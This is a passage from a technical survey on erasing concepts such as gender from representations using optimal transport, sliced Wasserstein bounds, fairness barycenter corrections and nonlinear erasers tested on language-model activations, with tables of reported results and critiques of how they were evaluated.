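W1 ≤ c_d · R · (SW1/R)^(1/d),

where c_d depends only on the dimension. To halve this bound, SW1 has to become 2^d times smaller. That is a factor of 1,024 in ten dimensions, and a factor with 1,234 digits in 4,096 dimensions. Since n samples determine SW1 to within about n^(−1/2), they bound W1 only to within about n^(−1/(2d)), which is slower than estimating W1 directly.

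The exponent 1/d cannot be improved. To prove this, Carlier and colleagues take a thin disc and shift parts of it by about ε at right angles to its surface, which makes W1 of order ε. The shift is clearly visible only along directions within an angle of about ε from that perpendicular, and these are so rare in high dimensions that SW1 is of order ε^d. The best exponent for W2 is still unknown.

Classes with a simple structure allow much better bounds. *A Lower Bound on the Sliced Wasserstein Comparison Constant for Translated Measures* (2026) gives exact formulas for shifted copies, for which SW1 is proportional to W1. In 4,096 dimensions it is about one eightieth as large. For normal distributions with mean 0 and the same axes, Thurin, Boyer and Nadjahi (2026), in *Convergence Rates for Distribution Matching with Sliced Optimal Transport*, prove

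W2² ≤ d(d + 2) · (M/m) · SW2²,

where M and m are the largest and smallest variances. The classes with swapped halves show that the growth with d² is real: their squared W2 distance is d(d + 2)/1.8 times the squared sliced distance.

The sliced distance is therefore better at detecting leakage than at ruling it out. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (Tran, 2025) compares the sliced distance between two samples with the distances obtained after randomly reshuffling their labels. The test detects differences of order n^(−1/2), the best possible rate for the kinds of distribution studied, and its power depends on the number of projections. If the test finds a difference between the edited classes, the concept is still there, but a probe might still succeed even when the test finds none.

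### Searching for the directions that matter

The max-sliced distance replaces the average over directions with the maximum. For the shift of length 10, it equals 10 in any dimension. *Sharp bounds for max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (2024) proves that the sampling error of this distance also has a bound that does not depend on the dimension.

The maximum still gives a weak guarantee in the worst case. The best exponent in the comparison with W1 rises from 1/d to 2/(d + 2), so in ten dimensions the sliced distance must shrink by a factor of 64, instead of 1,024, to halve the bound. Niles-Weed and Shkrob (2026), in *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances*, prove that no larger exponent is possible. Their example spreads many thin discs over many orientations, so that only a few of the differences are clear in any one direction. They also prove a much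 better bound for the case where one distribution consists of N separate points and transport moves all mass to the nearest point. In that case, W2 is at most a constant times √d·N times the sliced distance.

Finding the direction with the largest W2 distance is hard, and a search may stop at a local optimum. Even the true maximum may be a poor direction for reading the concept. Suppose two equally common normal classes have means that differ by 2 in a coordinate with standard deviation 10, and by 1 in a coordinate with standard deviation 0.1. The max-sliced distance is reached along the line between the means, where a probe is right only 55% of the time, although the second coordinate alone identifies the class almost perfectly. Whitening the activations with the within-class covariance before the search would fix this mismatch between distance and readability.

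A single direction also shows little of a concept spread over many directions. One remedy is to project onto k dimensions at once. Averaging over random k-dimensional projections hardly helps, because Carlier and colleagues' exponent only rises to 1/(d − k + 1), which is 1/4,087 for k = 10 and d = 4,096. The subspace robust distance instead uses the worst-case projection. Each coupling (X, Y) has a matrix E[(X − Y)(X − Y)ᵀ], whose eigenvalues are the mean squared displacements along perpendicular axes. The squared distance is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues, minimized over all couplings.

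This distance is at least as large as the W2 distance between any pair of k-dimensional projections. It can therefore replace the W2 distance in the earlier bound on probes of limited steepness, provided the probes read only k directions. *Dimension-free regimes for unadjusted Langevin in ridge-separable models* (2026) prefers it to the sliced distance because an average over random directions controls only typical projections. For the classes with swapped halves and k = 10, its square is 10, compared with 0.0004 for the sliced distance. *Partial Identification under High-Dimensional Potential Outcomes and Confounders via Optimal Transport* (2026) combines both ideas by searching for a subspace where most of the difference lies and using a sliced lower bound for the remaining directions.

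### Use for fair representations

Researchers have used sliced penalties to train fair representations, but mostly in very few dimensions. *Learning with Differentially Private (Sliced) Wasserstein Gradients* (2025) trains an autoencoder with a two-dimensional code and a sliced penalty based on 50 directions. It reports the accuracy and disparate impact of a classifier trained on the code, but not how well a probe recovers the sensitive attribute. *Towards Marginal Fairness Sliced Wasserstein Barycenter* (2024) also uses a two-dimensional code, for handwritten digits. Its penalty made the codes of different classes more alike but worsened the reconstructed images. Dilution is hardly an issue in two dimensions, so neither experiment shows how such penalties would work on language model activations.

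Leakage figures are available for a related method that slices mutual information instead of W2. In *Scalable Infomin Learning*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) remove protected attributes with a slicing-based penalty that has an explicit formula. In *Max-Sliced Mutual Information*, Tsur, Goldfeld and Greenewald (2023) replace this penalty with the largest mutual information between k-dimensional projections of two variables. A neural network estimates this quantity while learning the projections. Mutual information does not change when we rescale the activations, so it avoids W2's insensitivity to small but readable differences.

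On census data, the measured dependence between the learned representation and the sensitive attribute was 0.795 without a penalty and 0.116 with Chen and colleagues' older method. Using one learned projection direction (k = 1) did worse than that method, at 0.220, but using six (k = 6) did much better, at 0.026.

### Erasing slice by slice

A sliced distance measures a difference without saying where each activation should go. Slice-and-match methods build a map from the same one-dimensional problems. Thurin and colleagues describe the procedure for moving one distribution onto a target:

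1. Draw a random orthonormal basis, meaning d perpendicular directions of length 1.
2. Along each direction, compute the one-dimensional transport map from the current distribution to the target by matching quantiles.
3. Move each activation a chosen fraction of the way to the point whose coordinates in this basis are the mapped values.
4. Repeat with a new basis.

To erase a concept, we can run this for each class with a common target. One full round gives every class the target's mean, which achieves linear guardedness. Later rounds remove differences that appear only in other directions.

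The guarantees for full erasure are limited. For normal distributions with the same mean, Thurin and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to the target if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. They give a convergence rate only for targets with the same variance in every direction, where the expected squared sliced distance after k rounds falls almost as fast as 1/k with the right step sizes. In their experiments with 5 to 100 dimensions, convergence slowed as the dimension grew. The procedure also converged for samples from mixtures of normal distributions, which the theory does not cover. But *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) cautions that a closely related method, which follows the gradient of the sliced distance, may never reach the target.

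Even when the procedure succeeds, the edit is generally larger than necessary. Take the earlier example of a normal distribution with variances 4 and 1 and the same shape turned by 45 degrees. One round along the coordinate axes and a second along the diagonals carry the first distribution exactly onto the second. The combined map has the matrix

[0.75, 0.50; 0.25, 1.50].

It is not symmetric, so it cannot be the optimal map. Its mean squared displacement is 1.00, compared with 0.94 for optimal transport.

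*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) adapts slice-and-match to erase a concept. Each round applies the same rotation to all activations, then maps each coordinate to a standard normal distribution, separately for each class. The rotations follow the principal axes of each class in turn, because these expose correlations that the next round can remove. The method does not aim for the smallest edit, since its target is the standard normal distribution rather than the barycenter. Every step is invertible within a class, so mapping an activation to the common distribution and then inverting another class's maps gives a counterfactual version, such as a biography's activation with the other gender.

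Saillenfest uses the true labels to fit the maps but a classifier to choose the map for each new input. The theory assumes that this classifier is perfect, but it also assumes that every class can produce every activation, which makes some errors unavoidable. He shows that these errors prevent the classes from fully converging to the target. If the maps themselves are perfect, the earlier bound for predicted labels applies, so little leakage remains when the classifier is rarely wrong.

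## What transport has achieved in algorithmic fairness

A predictor satisfies demographic parity if its output is statistically independent of the protected attribute. Full erasure is the same condition applied to an edited activation X' and a concept label Z. It is also equivalent to demographic parity, with respect to Z, for every predictor that reads only X'. If X' is independent of Z, then so is anything computed from X', so every such predictor satisfies parity. Conversely, if every such predictor satisfies parity, no probe can predict Z from X' better than a constant guess. The same holds for a row in a table of job applicants, since it is also a vector.

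Fairness researchers have worked on the erasure problem for years, but mostly for a single number, such as a predicted salary. In that case, sorting solves the problem.

### The best fair prediction

Let f(X, Z) be the best prediction of an outcome Y from a person's features X and group Z. Any other prediction g has the mean squared error

E(Y − g)² = E(Y − f)² + E(f − g)²,

because the errors of the best prediction are uncorrelated with every function of X and Z. The first term doesn't depend on g, so the best fair prediction is the smallest edit of f that makes it independent of Z. If f has a density in each group, the barycenter theorem of Chzhen and colleagues gives this edit explicitly:

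g(x, z) = Σ p_z' Q_z'(F_z(f(x, z))).

Here F_z is the cumulative distribution function of f in group z, Q_z' is the quantile function of f in group z', and the sum runs over all groups z'. F_z converts a person's prediction into a rank within their own group, and the sum averages the predictions that people of that rank receive in each group. In this setting the transport cost equals the increase in prediction error, whereas for activations it is only a proxy for lost usefulness.

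In *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020), Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet independently proved a version for predictions with several coordinates. They showed that their estimator's error approaches the lowest possible error as the sample grows. Chzhen and colleagues also bounded the error for finite samples.

Suppose 30% of a company's staff are women, and at some rank the market salary is $40,000 for women and $50,000 for men. The formula sets both salaries at 0.3 · 40,000 + 0.7 · 50,000 = $47,000, so the woman gains $7,000 and the man loses $3,000. Chzhen and colleagues point out that such a pair can cost the employer more than before, in this case $4,000 more. The company's total wage bill doesn't change, however, because it has seven men for every three women.

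The barycenter minimises the total squared change in salaries, regardless of whose salaries change. It cuts the men's pay, and they may object that they did nothing to deserve this. If we require that nobody lose pay, the cheapest fair rule pays everyone the highest salary that any group receives at their rank. With a gap of $10,000 at every rank, this rule raises the average salary by $3,000, and the mean squared change is 30 million squared dollars instead of the barycenter's 21 million.

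To apply the formula, Chzhen and colleagues need a trained predictor and a sample of people from each group, whose outcomes they don't have to know. They use half of each sample to estimate ranks and the other half to estimate quantiles. For new people, the expected Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between two groups' predictions (the largest difference between their cumulative distribution functions) is then at most

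6/√(N + 1),

where N is the size of the smaller sample. With 10,000 people per group the bound is 0.06. It holds for any predictor and any distribution of the data.

The bound limits what a single cutoff can reveal, but a more flexible probe could still learn a lot about the group. With equal-sized samples, the corrected predictions can take only about N/2 different values, and random gaps in the samples reveal the group, as they do with nearest-neighbour transport. A probe with enough new predictions to learn the pattern could identify the group 75% of the time, however large the samples are. In one dimension, a simple remedy is to round the predictions so that about 100 of these values merge into one, which lowers the figure to about 53%.

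### Error and disparity on five datasets

Chzhen and colleagues tested the correction on five datasets: the community crime rates and law students' grades described earlier, grades from a US survey of young people, the final grades of 649 Portuguese secondary-school pupils, and the first-semester grades of 5,000 students at an unnamed university. The protected attribute was race in the first three and gender in the other two. They trained on 70% of the data, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

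The table shows their results for random forests. Each cell gives the mean squared error, followed by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the groups' predictions. The middle column is for a 2019 method by Agarwal, Dudík and Wu that builds the fairness constraint into training.

| Dataset | Unadjusted | Agarwal, Dudík and Wu | Barycenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.020 / 0.45 | 0.029 / 0.13 | 0.033 / 0.08 |
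| Law students | 0.046 / 0.11 | 0.050 / 0.04 | 0.064 / 0.02 |
| Youth survey | 0.055 / 0.55 | 0.065 / 0.07 | 0.070 / 0.03 |
| Portuguese pupils | 3.59 / 0.45 | 3.87 / 0.07 | 4.18 / 0.02 |
| University | 1.31 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.02 | 1.49 / 0.01 |

The barycenter correction cut the disparity by about 53% on average compared with the earlier method, and raised the error by about 12%. The error rose by between 14% and 65% compared with no adjustment. The largest rise was on the crime data, where the average normalised crime rate was 0.35 in communities with a larger share of Black residents and 0.13 in the others, so a fair predictor cannot reflect a large real difference. The 39% rise for the law students is harder to explain, because the groups' predictions hardly differed before the correction. Some of it may be estimation error.

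The smallest reported disparities look implausibly small. The Portuguese test sets contained about 195 pupils, and two groups of about 100 drawn from the same distribution would differ by about 0.12 on average by chance, so a reported value of 0.02 is hard to accept as a measurement on new pupils. On the crime data, chance alone would give about 0.07, so the reported 0.08 is what we would expect from a correction that works.

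### Repairing the data instead

Correcting a prediction protects only that prediction, so an organisation that shares its data, or trains many models on it, may prefer to repair the data once. *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2015) describes an early method that repairs each column of the data separately. It finds each person's rank within their own group, then moves their value toward the median of all the groups' values at that rank, as far as the user chooses.

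Column-wise repair misses group differences that appear only when columns are considered together. Suppose a table has two columns, and each follows a standard normal distribution among both women and men. The correlation is 0.8 for women and −0.8 for men. Each column already satisfies parity, so the repair changes nothing. Yet a probe that guesses "woman" when the two values have the same sign, and "man" otherwise, is right 80% of the time.

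Johndrow and Lum (2019), in *An Algorithm for Removing Sensitive Information*, deal with this by repairing the columns in sequence. For each column, they match the groups' distributions among people with the same values in the earlier columns. In the example, we could leave the first column x₁ alone, subtract 0.8x₁ from the second column for women and add 0.8x₁ for men. The rows then carry no information about gender, and the mean squared edit is 0.64. In general, the result depends on the order of the columns.

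Del Barrio and colleagues proposed moving whole rows to their barycenter, which requires a mean squared edit of only 0.40 in this example. The barycenter has two uncorrelated columns, each with variance 0.8. Random repair is a partial version of this method. But joint repair needs transport maps between whole rows, which are hard to estimate when there are many columns.

Xu and Strohmer make joint repair practical by matching only means and covariances. They use the same class-specific affine maps as QLEACE. These maps would solve the example exactly because both groups are normally distributed.

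Xu and Strohmer also edit the outcomes in the training data. Suppose the repaired features have the same distribution in both groups, but at every value of the features, men earn $4,000 more than women. A model given only the features will satisfy parity, but a model also given gender can add the difference back. If there are equally many women and men, raising the women's recorded earnings by $2,000 and lowering the men's by the same amount before training removes the difference. In general, Xu and Strohmer take the best linear predictions of the outcome from the repaired features, compute the affine maps that carry each group's predictions to a common barycenter, and apply those maps to the outcomes. If features and outcomes are jointly normal within each group, this gives the best fair training data. Otherwise, it gives the best that affine maps can produce.

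In experiments, models trained on the repaired data were almost as accurate as models whose predictions were corrected directly at the barycenter. The repair also worked better than earlier methods that recode each person into a few yes-or-no features. But accurate predictions under parity don't rule out leakage from the repaired rows. The repair also shares QLEACE's weaknesses, including the risk of backfiring.

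Correcting predictions and repairing data also differ in who must know the protected attribute. A company that corrects predictions must keep each person's group on file until the final step. Xu and Strohmer add that when one organisation passes its corrected predictions to another, the second needs the attribute again to correct its own model. Later users of repaired data don't need it, but somebody must still know a new applicant's group to choose the map for their row. A predictor that never sees the attribute can also satisfy parity, but it usually loses more accuracy.

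### Image classifiers and the case against parity

Ratz, Hu and Charpentier (2023), in *Fairness Explainability using Optimal Transport with Applications in Image Classification*, applied the quantile formula to CelebA photographs. They took a pretrained image network, kept its weights fixed, and appended the person's gender to the 2,048 numbers it computes for each photograph. They then trained a few layers on top to predict whether the dataset labels the person as attractive, bearded or young. A final step corrected the score in less than 0.1 seconds on average.

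The classifier takes each person's gender as an input because the correction needs their rank within that gender. Leaving gender out wouldn't help much, because the network can infer it from hair or jewellery.

| Predicted label | AUROC before | AUROC after | Disparity before | Disparity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 0.855 | 0.769 | 0.447 | 0.011 |
| Beard | 0.941 | 0.731 | 0.896 | 0.010 |
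| Young | 0.858 | 0.810 | 0.323 | 0.013 |

The disparity is again the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. With about 40,000 test photographs, chance alone would produce a value near 0.009, so the correction removed practically all of the disparity. Because the correction preserves the order of scores within each gender, the loss in AUROC must come from comparisons between a woman and a man.

Almost everyone with a beard in the dataset is a man, yet parity requires the beard classifier to give women high scores as often as men. Ratz and colleagues chose the task because the bias is easy to see, but nobody would want this correction in practice. Parity makes more sense when the difference in outcomes reflects unfair treatment, as it may with salaries, or when legality depends on effects as well as intentions. In Griggs v. Duke Power, the US Supreme Court ruled against job requirements that excluded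 Black applicants at a higher rate and did not measure ability to do the work.

Xu and Strohmer discuss three common criticisms of parity: it lowers accuracy, it lets an employer choose carelessly from a minority group, whose poor results seem to justify the original prejudice, and it can hold for a group as a whole but fail for part of it. They argue that the barycenter addresses the first two, because it gives up only as much accuracy as parity requires and favours the best-ranked people in every group. It does not address the third, since predictions can satisfy parity by race and parity by gender while Black women still receive lower scores than everyone else. Making every combination of race and gender its own class would fix this, but each class would contain fewer people from whom to estimate ranks.

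In their later work on machine unlearning, Xu and Strohmer compared the barycenter correction with several alternatives, including column-wise repair and a penalty on the mutual information between prediction and group. All methods used the same small neural network, and each had a setting that traded accuracy against parity.

| Dataset | Predicted outcome | Protected attribute | Inputs | Examples | Best trade-off |
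|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Gender | 16 | 48,842 | Penalty |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | Race | 8 | 5,300 | Penalty |
| Bank | Subscription | Marital status | 51 | 45,211 | Barycenter, slightly |
| CelebA | Smiling | Gender | 512 | 202,599 | Barycenter, slightly |

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns squared error and exact independence. Xu and Strohmer measured disparity as the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.1 and half scores 0.9, that difference is zero, although the score identifies the group perfectly. The barycenter correction gives up accuracy to equalise the whole distribution of scores, but equalising more than the averages doesn't improve this measure. The penalty instead concerns the predicted class, which is independent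 of the group when the averages are equal.

In the same work, Xu and Strohmer edited whole photographs. They trained neural transport solvers to turn smiling faces into unsmiling ones and women's faces into men's, then averaged each photograph with its transformed version, pixel by pixel, to reach the barycenter. In their published examples, the smile or the signs of gender fade while pose and lighting mostly stay the same.

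They did not measure leakage. A face that looks neutral to people may still contain patterns that a probe can detect, and the solver may add others. They also show a map for only one of the two groups in each case, but full erasure requires both groups to end up with the same distribution. They acknowledge that squared pixel differences don't match how people perceive faces, and suggest measuring distance between learned features instead.

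### Partial parity and parity among equals

Two papers from 2026 relax or refine the requirement. Wang and colleagues let the groups' predictions differ by a chosen W2 distance, and tested this on the incomes of 207,019 Californian adults. Their model predicted log income from nine features, including age, education and occupation. They used race only to define the groups. They learned the correction on one part of the data and measured the result on another.

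With White and non-White adults as the two groups, aiming for full parity removed more than 90% of the gap on new data. The share of variance that the model explained fell only from 0.582 to 0.574. This drop was small because the original gap was small. People with the same rank in the two groups had predicted incomes that differed by roughly 20%, far less than in the crime data.

On the real data, allowing about half of the original gap to remain recovered 61% of the lost accuracy. The theory of partial transport predicts about three quarters, which roughly matches the simulations of Wang and colleagues. Part of the shortfall probably comes from estimating ranks, which the unadjusted model doesn't require.

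With White, Black and Asian adults as three groups, the largest gap on new data fell by 71%, again with little loss of accuracy. The largest gap was always between Black and Asian adults, even though about three quarters of the sample was White. Comparing each minority only with White adults would have missed it. We can miss a gap in the same way when we erase a concept with many values, such as profession, and test only whether a probe can tell each class from the most common one.

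Parity can also give the same predictions to people of very different ability. In a simulation by Generali Lince and colleagues, two groups have the same distribution of ability, but the feature that predicts the outcome rises with ability in one group and falls with it in the other. Overall parity gives equal predictions to people with equal ranks, so the most able members of the first group receive the same predictions as the least able members of the second.

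Their alternative is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction have the same distribution as if they had the same ability but belonged to the other group. They assume that ability is independent of group and can be computed from a person's features and group. Counterfactual fairness then means parity among people of equal ability. The best predictor again follows the quantile formula, but with ranks taken among group members of the same ability. Since ability varies continuously, Generali Lince and colleagues divide it into intervals and apply the formula within each one. Their bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly like n^(−1/3), where n is the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

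They tested the method on Black and White students in a dataset of more than 21,000 US law students, estimating ability separately with a causal model and an autoencoder. The table gives the root mean squared error and the squared W2 disparity, each divided by the unadjusted model's value. The first method in each block predicts grades from estimated ability alone.

| Ability estimate | Method | Error | Disparity at equal ability | Overall disparity |
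|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Ability alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Causal model | Overall parity | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.0046 |
| Causal model | Parity at equal ability | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| Autoencoder | Ability alone | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | Overall parity | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder | Parity at equal ability | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

Overall parity removed 91% of the disparity among students of equal ability when the causal model estimated ability, but made that disparity almost 17 times as large when the autoencoder did. Parity at equal ability removed nearly all of the overall disparity with the causal model's estimate, but left 77% of it with the autoencoder's. Whether a correction is fair in this sense therefore depends heavily on ability, which nobody observes. Generali Lince and colleagues warn that bias may persist if the estimated ability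 still depends on race.

### From predictions to activations

The argument for the barycenter and the affine maps both work in any number of dimensions, but ranks exist only in one. Two people with the same corrected salary had the same rank within their groups, which gives them a reason to accept the result. Activations have many dimensions, so they have no such rank. Transport pairs women's activations with men's in the way that minimizes total displacement, which doesn't guarantee that the paired biographies have anything meaningful in common.

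The guarantee of 6/√(N + 1) also depends on having a single number to correct. The method of Ratz and colleagues avoids the slow convergence of high-dimensional transport by correcting only the score and leaving the network's 2,048 numbers unchanged. This is enough if people see only the score, but anyone who can read the 2,048 numbers can still recover gender from them. The three corrected scores may also reveal gender when combined, because each was corrected separately, and this column-wise repair does not correct the relationships between them.

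A disparity small enough to count as success for a single prediction can still be too large for an activation. Suppose an eraser leaves the means of two normally distributed classes a tenth of a standard deviation apart in each of 768 independent coordinates. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the classes is then 0.04 in every coordinate, as low as many of the corrected values in the fairness experiments. But a linear probe can add up the 768 small shifts and identify the class 92% of the time.

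## Nonlinear erasers and transport maps tested on activations

Four recent erasers are designed to hide a concept in language-model activations from nonlinear probes. None is designed to find the smallest edit, and none moves the classes to a barycenter. All four use the concept labels only during fitting, so they can process a new input without its label and cannot backfire.

### How the four erasers work

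Three of the erasers reduce the same measure of difference between classes, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity score for two activations, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), which is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for activations much further apart than σ. For two classes,

MMD² = E k(X₀, X₀') + E k(X₁, X₁') − 2E k(X₀, X₁),

where X_z and X_z' are independent draws from class z. The first two terms are the average similarities within the classes and the last is twice the average similarity between them. The result is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

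MMD is much easier to estimate and minimise than a W2 distance, but it too can be tiny when a probe can separate the classes. Suppose the women's activations lie at even multiples of 0.01 and the men's at odd multiples, spread over the same range. With σ = 1, MMD is practically zero, yet a probe that distinguishes even from odd multiples classifies every activation correctly.

LEOPARD, the eraser in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, is an orthogonal projection. The user chooses how many directions to keep, and gradient descent finds directions that give a small MMD between the projected classes, summed over five values of σ. A cascaded version first removes the difference in means with an orthogonal form of LEACE, because training on MMD alone tends to leave some of that difference.

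An orthogonal projection preserves the distance between two activations only if they differ solely in the directions it keeps. The paper argues that orthogonal projection preserves distances, but keeping 150 of BERT's 768 directions deletes the other 618. If the activations have mean zero, the mean squared size of the edit equals the total variance along the deleted directions, and the training objective doesn't limit it.

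Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a closely related measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC measures the dependence between two variables, here the edited activation and the label. For two classes with a simple coding of the label, it equals 2p₀²p₁² · MMD², so reducing one reduces the other. Obliviator works in rounds of two steps:

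1. Train a small neural network whose output has low HSIC with the concept and high HSIC with both the original activation and the network's own input. If task labels such as professions are available, a further term rewards dependence on them.
2. Among functions of that output that are uncorrelated with the concept, select those most strongly correlated with the information to keep. Their values become the input of the next round.

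Akbari and colleagues use many rounds because a single network, even a deeper one, stalled before it had removed gender.

The conditional autoencoder in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* is trained to minimise both reconstruction error, which its retention theorem calls for, and the HSIC between its codes and the concept. The encoder turns each activation into a code of 512 numbers. Before computing the HSIC penalty, the method scales every code to length one so that the encoder cannot lower HSIC just by shrinking the codes. The penalty therefore does not measure gender information in a code's length, which a probe could detect.

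Edit cost is undefined for Obliviator's output and for the code, because neither lies in the original activation space. The decoder can map the code back to that space. If it uses the same concept value for every code, the result depends only on the code, so it contains no more information about the concept than the code does.

MANCE, from Avitan and colleagues, stays in the original space and is the only one of the four that limits how far activations move. It trains a neural network probe and then repeats these steps 60 times, with a newly trained probe every eighth round:

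1. Find the activation's nearest neighbours among unedited activations, and compute the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
2. Take the gradient of the probe's output with respect to the activation, project it onto those directions, and give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more.
3. Subtract a multiple of the activation's component along the resulting direction. The step may cover at most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours.

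MANCE is based on the idea that natural activations occupy a thin, curved region of the space, and that edits that stay within it do less damage to other concepts. But the cap on step size applies to each round separately, so 60 rounds could move an activation up to six times the average distance to its neighbours. MANCE also takes the largest step the cap allows, whereas an eraser that minimises the size of the edit would take the smallest step that works. MANCE++, the version with the best results, first applies LEACE and deletes the two directions in which the class covariances differ most.

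### Results on Bias in Bios

Both groups of results in the table come from BERT activations of the biographies. The first group uses a standard neural network probe from the scikit-learn library. The second uses a probe with five hidden layers and counts the best result of three training runs. The chance level for gender is 53.5% in the first group and 53.7% in the second. Always guessing the most common profession would be right about a third of the time.

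| Tested in | Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* | None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| | FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| | KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| | LEOPARD, 150 directions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| | LEOPARD, 50 directions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* | Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% |
| | Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
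| | Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |
| | Autoencoder, stronger penalty | 54.7% | 72.3% |

All four papers claim the best results at the time of publication. In the table, LEOPARD keeps more profession accuracy than Obliviator when gender accuracy is about 56%, but the two figures come from different papers that used different probes, so we can't tell from them which eraser is better. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tested both erasers with the stronger probe, and the autoencoder did better than either.

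It also outperformed Obliviator on activations from three other models. On GPT-2, it kept about 70% profession accuracy at a gender accuracy of 58%, compared with 56% to 65% for the two versions of Obliviator. On DeepSeek-LLM-7B, it kept 76% at a gender accuracy of 57%, compared with 50% to 70%. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, it kept 81%, compared with 66% to 74%, but gender accuracy was still about 63%.

The comparison warrants caution because the paper trained each configuration with five random seeds and reported the one with the best trade-off between profession and gender accuracy, whereas Akbari and colleagues reported the worst of their runs.

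Avitan and colleagues used activations from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They measured how much gender information each eraser could remove without lowering profession accuracy by more than a fixed amount. With a limit of five percentage points, MANCE++ brought the gender probe's accuracy to within half a point of chance on 12 of the 13 models, and Obliviator did so on none. With a limit of one point, MANCE++ did so on three. They did not compare MANCE with LEOPARD or the autoencoder, so there is no ranking of all four methods under the same conditions.

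That test was harder for Obliviator than its original test. Obliviator needs large samples to estimate HSIC well, and Avitan and colleagues fitted every eraser on 7,200 biographies, compared with about 260,000 in the usual training set. Their two summary tables are inconsistent about how often Obliviator stayed within the one-point limit. It did so for 13 of 39 combinations of model and concept in one table and for all 39 in the other.

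Some evidence suggests that staying close to natural activations helps. Avitan and colleagues compared MANCE++ with a version that follows the probe's full gradient, and this version left 6 to 10 points of leakage under the same limits. But it also replaces the individual caps with one step multiplier for all activations, so badly chosen step lengths could explain some of the difference.

Erasing a concept also harms a task more when the two are closely associated. Akbari and colleagues varied this association in a collection of tweets labelled for sentiment and for dialect, a proxy for race. When happy and sad tweets each contained equal shares of both dialects, lowering race accuracy to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of the sad tweets in the other, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. The loss also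 depends on the model. Obliviator, when given profession labels, removed gender from DeepSeek activations with only a mild loss of profession accuracy, but the loss on BERT was much larger.

### When a probe at chance misses the concept

When a probe performs near chance, the concept may be gone or the probe may have failed to learn. Akbari and colleagues saw the second case. After erasure with a single deep network, their neural network probes performed at chance, but a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw very fine boundaries, recovered gender with about 80% accuracy. When they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural network probes reached a similar accuracy. They therefore report the highest accuracy among ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines).

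In a similar case from the MANCE experiments, the gender probe for Gemma-3-12B was right 53.9% of the time after LEACE, exactly the chance level. After Avitan and colleagues deleted two more directions, it was right 60.6% of the time. Deleting directions cannot add information about gender, so the first probe must have missed information that was there.

The method of choosing a round in these experiments also biases the reported accuracy toward chance. Avitan and colleagues evaluated each round on the test set and reported the round whose probe accuracy was closest to chance within the limit. With 2,400 test examples, accuracy varies by about one percentage point from sampling alone. If several rounds have a true leakage of one or two points, one of them will probably have a measured leakage very close to zero. Evaluating the chosen round once on a second test set would remove this bias.

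Fairness figures provide another check. The predicted profession is computed from the edited activation, so if predictions still differ between women and men, the activations do too. After LEOPARD with 50 directions, the gaps between women and men in the rates of the 28 predicted professions add up to 0.29. Half of this sum is the total variation distance between the two sets of predictions, so someone who guesses gender from the predicted profession alone can reach a balanced accuracy of about 57%. The gender probe's accuracy was barely above chance, at 54.1% against 53.5%.

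The discrepancy is larger for Obliviator. Akbari and colleagues give an average gap of 0.0147 per profession after erasure on BERT, down from 0.0204. Over 28 professions this adds up to 0.41, enough to guess gender from the predicted profession with a balanced accuracy of 60%. The ordinary accuracy would be at least 57.4%, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the same gender. Unless they measured these gaps well before the end of the erasure, gender could still be guessed better than chance from the predicted profession alone.

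Part of the problem is that accuracy can miss weak evidence when classes are unequal in size. A probe that detects weak evidence that a biography describes a woman will still predict "man" if that evidence does not outweigh the larger share of men. Accuracy then does not reflect the evidence, although balanced accuracy or cross-entropy loss would.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* also reports description length, the measure Quirke and Belrose used for images. By this measure, gender was harder to learn after FaRM (237 kilobits) than after LEOPARD with 50 directions (194 kilobits), even though the final probe predicted it better after FaRM.

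The autoencoder received the most varied tests. On the biographies, a different neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier recovered gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy. On the tweets labelled for whether they mention another user, the nearest-neighbour classifier recovered race with 57.3% accuracy and the neural network with 52.9%, where chance was 50.1%.

The paper also reports a permutation test, which compares the measured HSIC with its values after the labels are randomly shuffled. With 1,000 tweets, the test rejected independence in none of 20 runs. With 5,000, it rejected independence in 13 of 20 runs on that dataset and 10 of 20 on the sentiment data, compared with about one in 20 expected by chance. The erasure was therefore incomplete, but the remaining dependence was too weak to detect in small samples.

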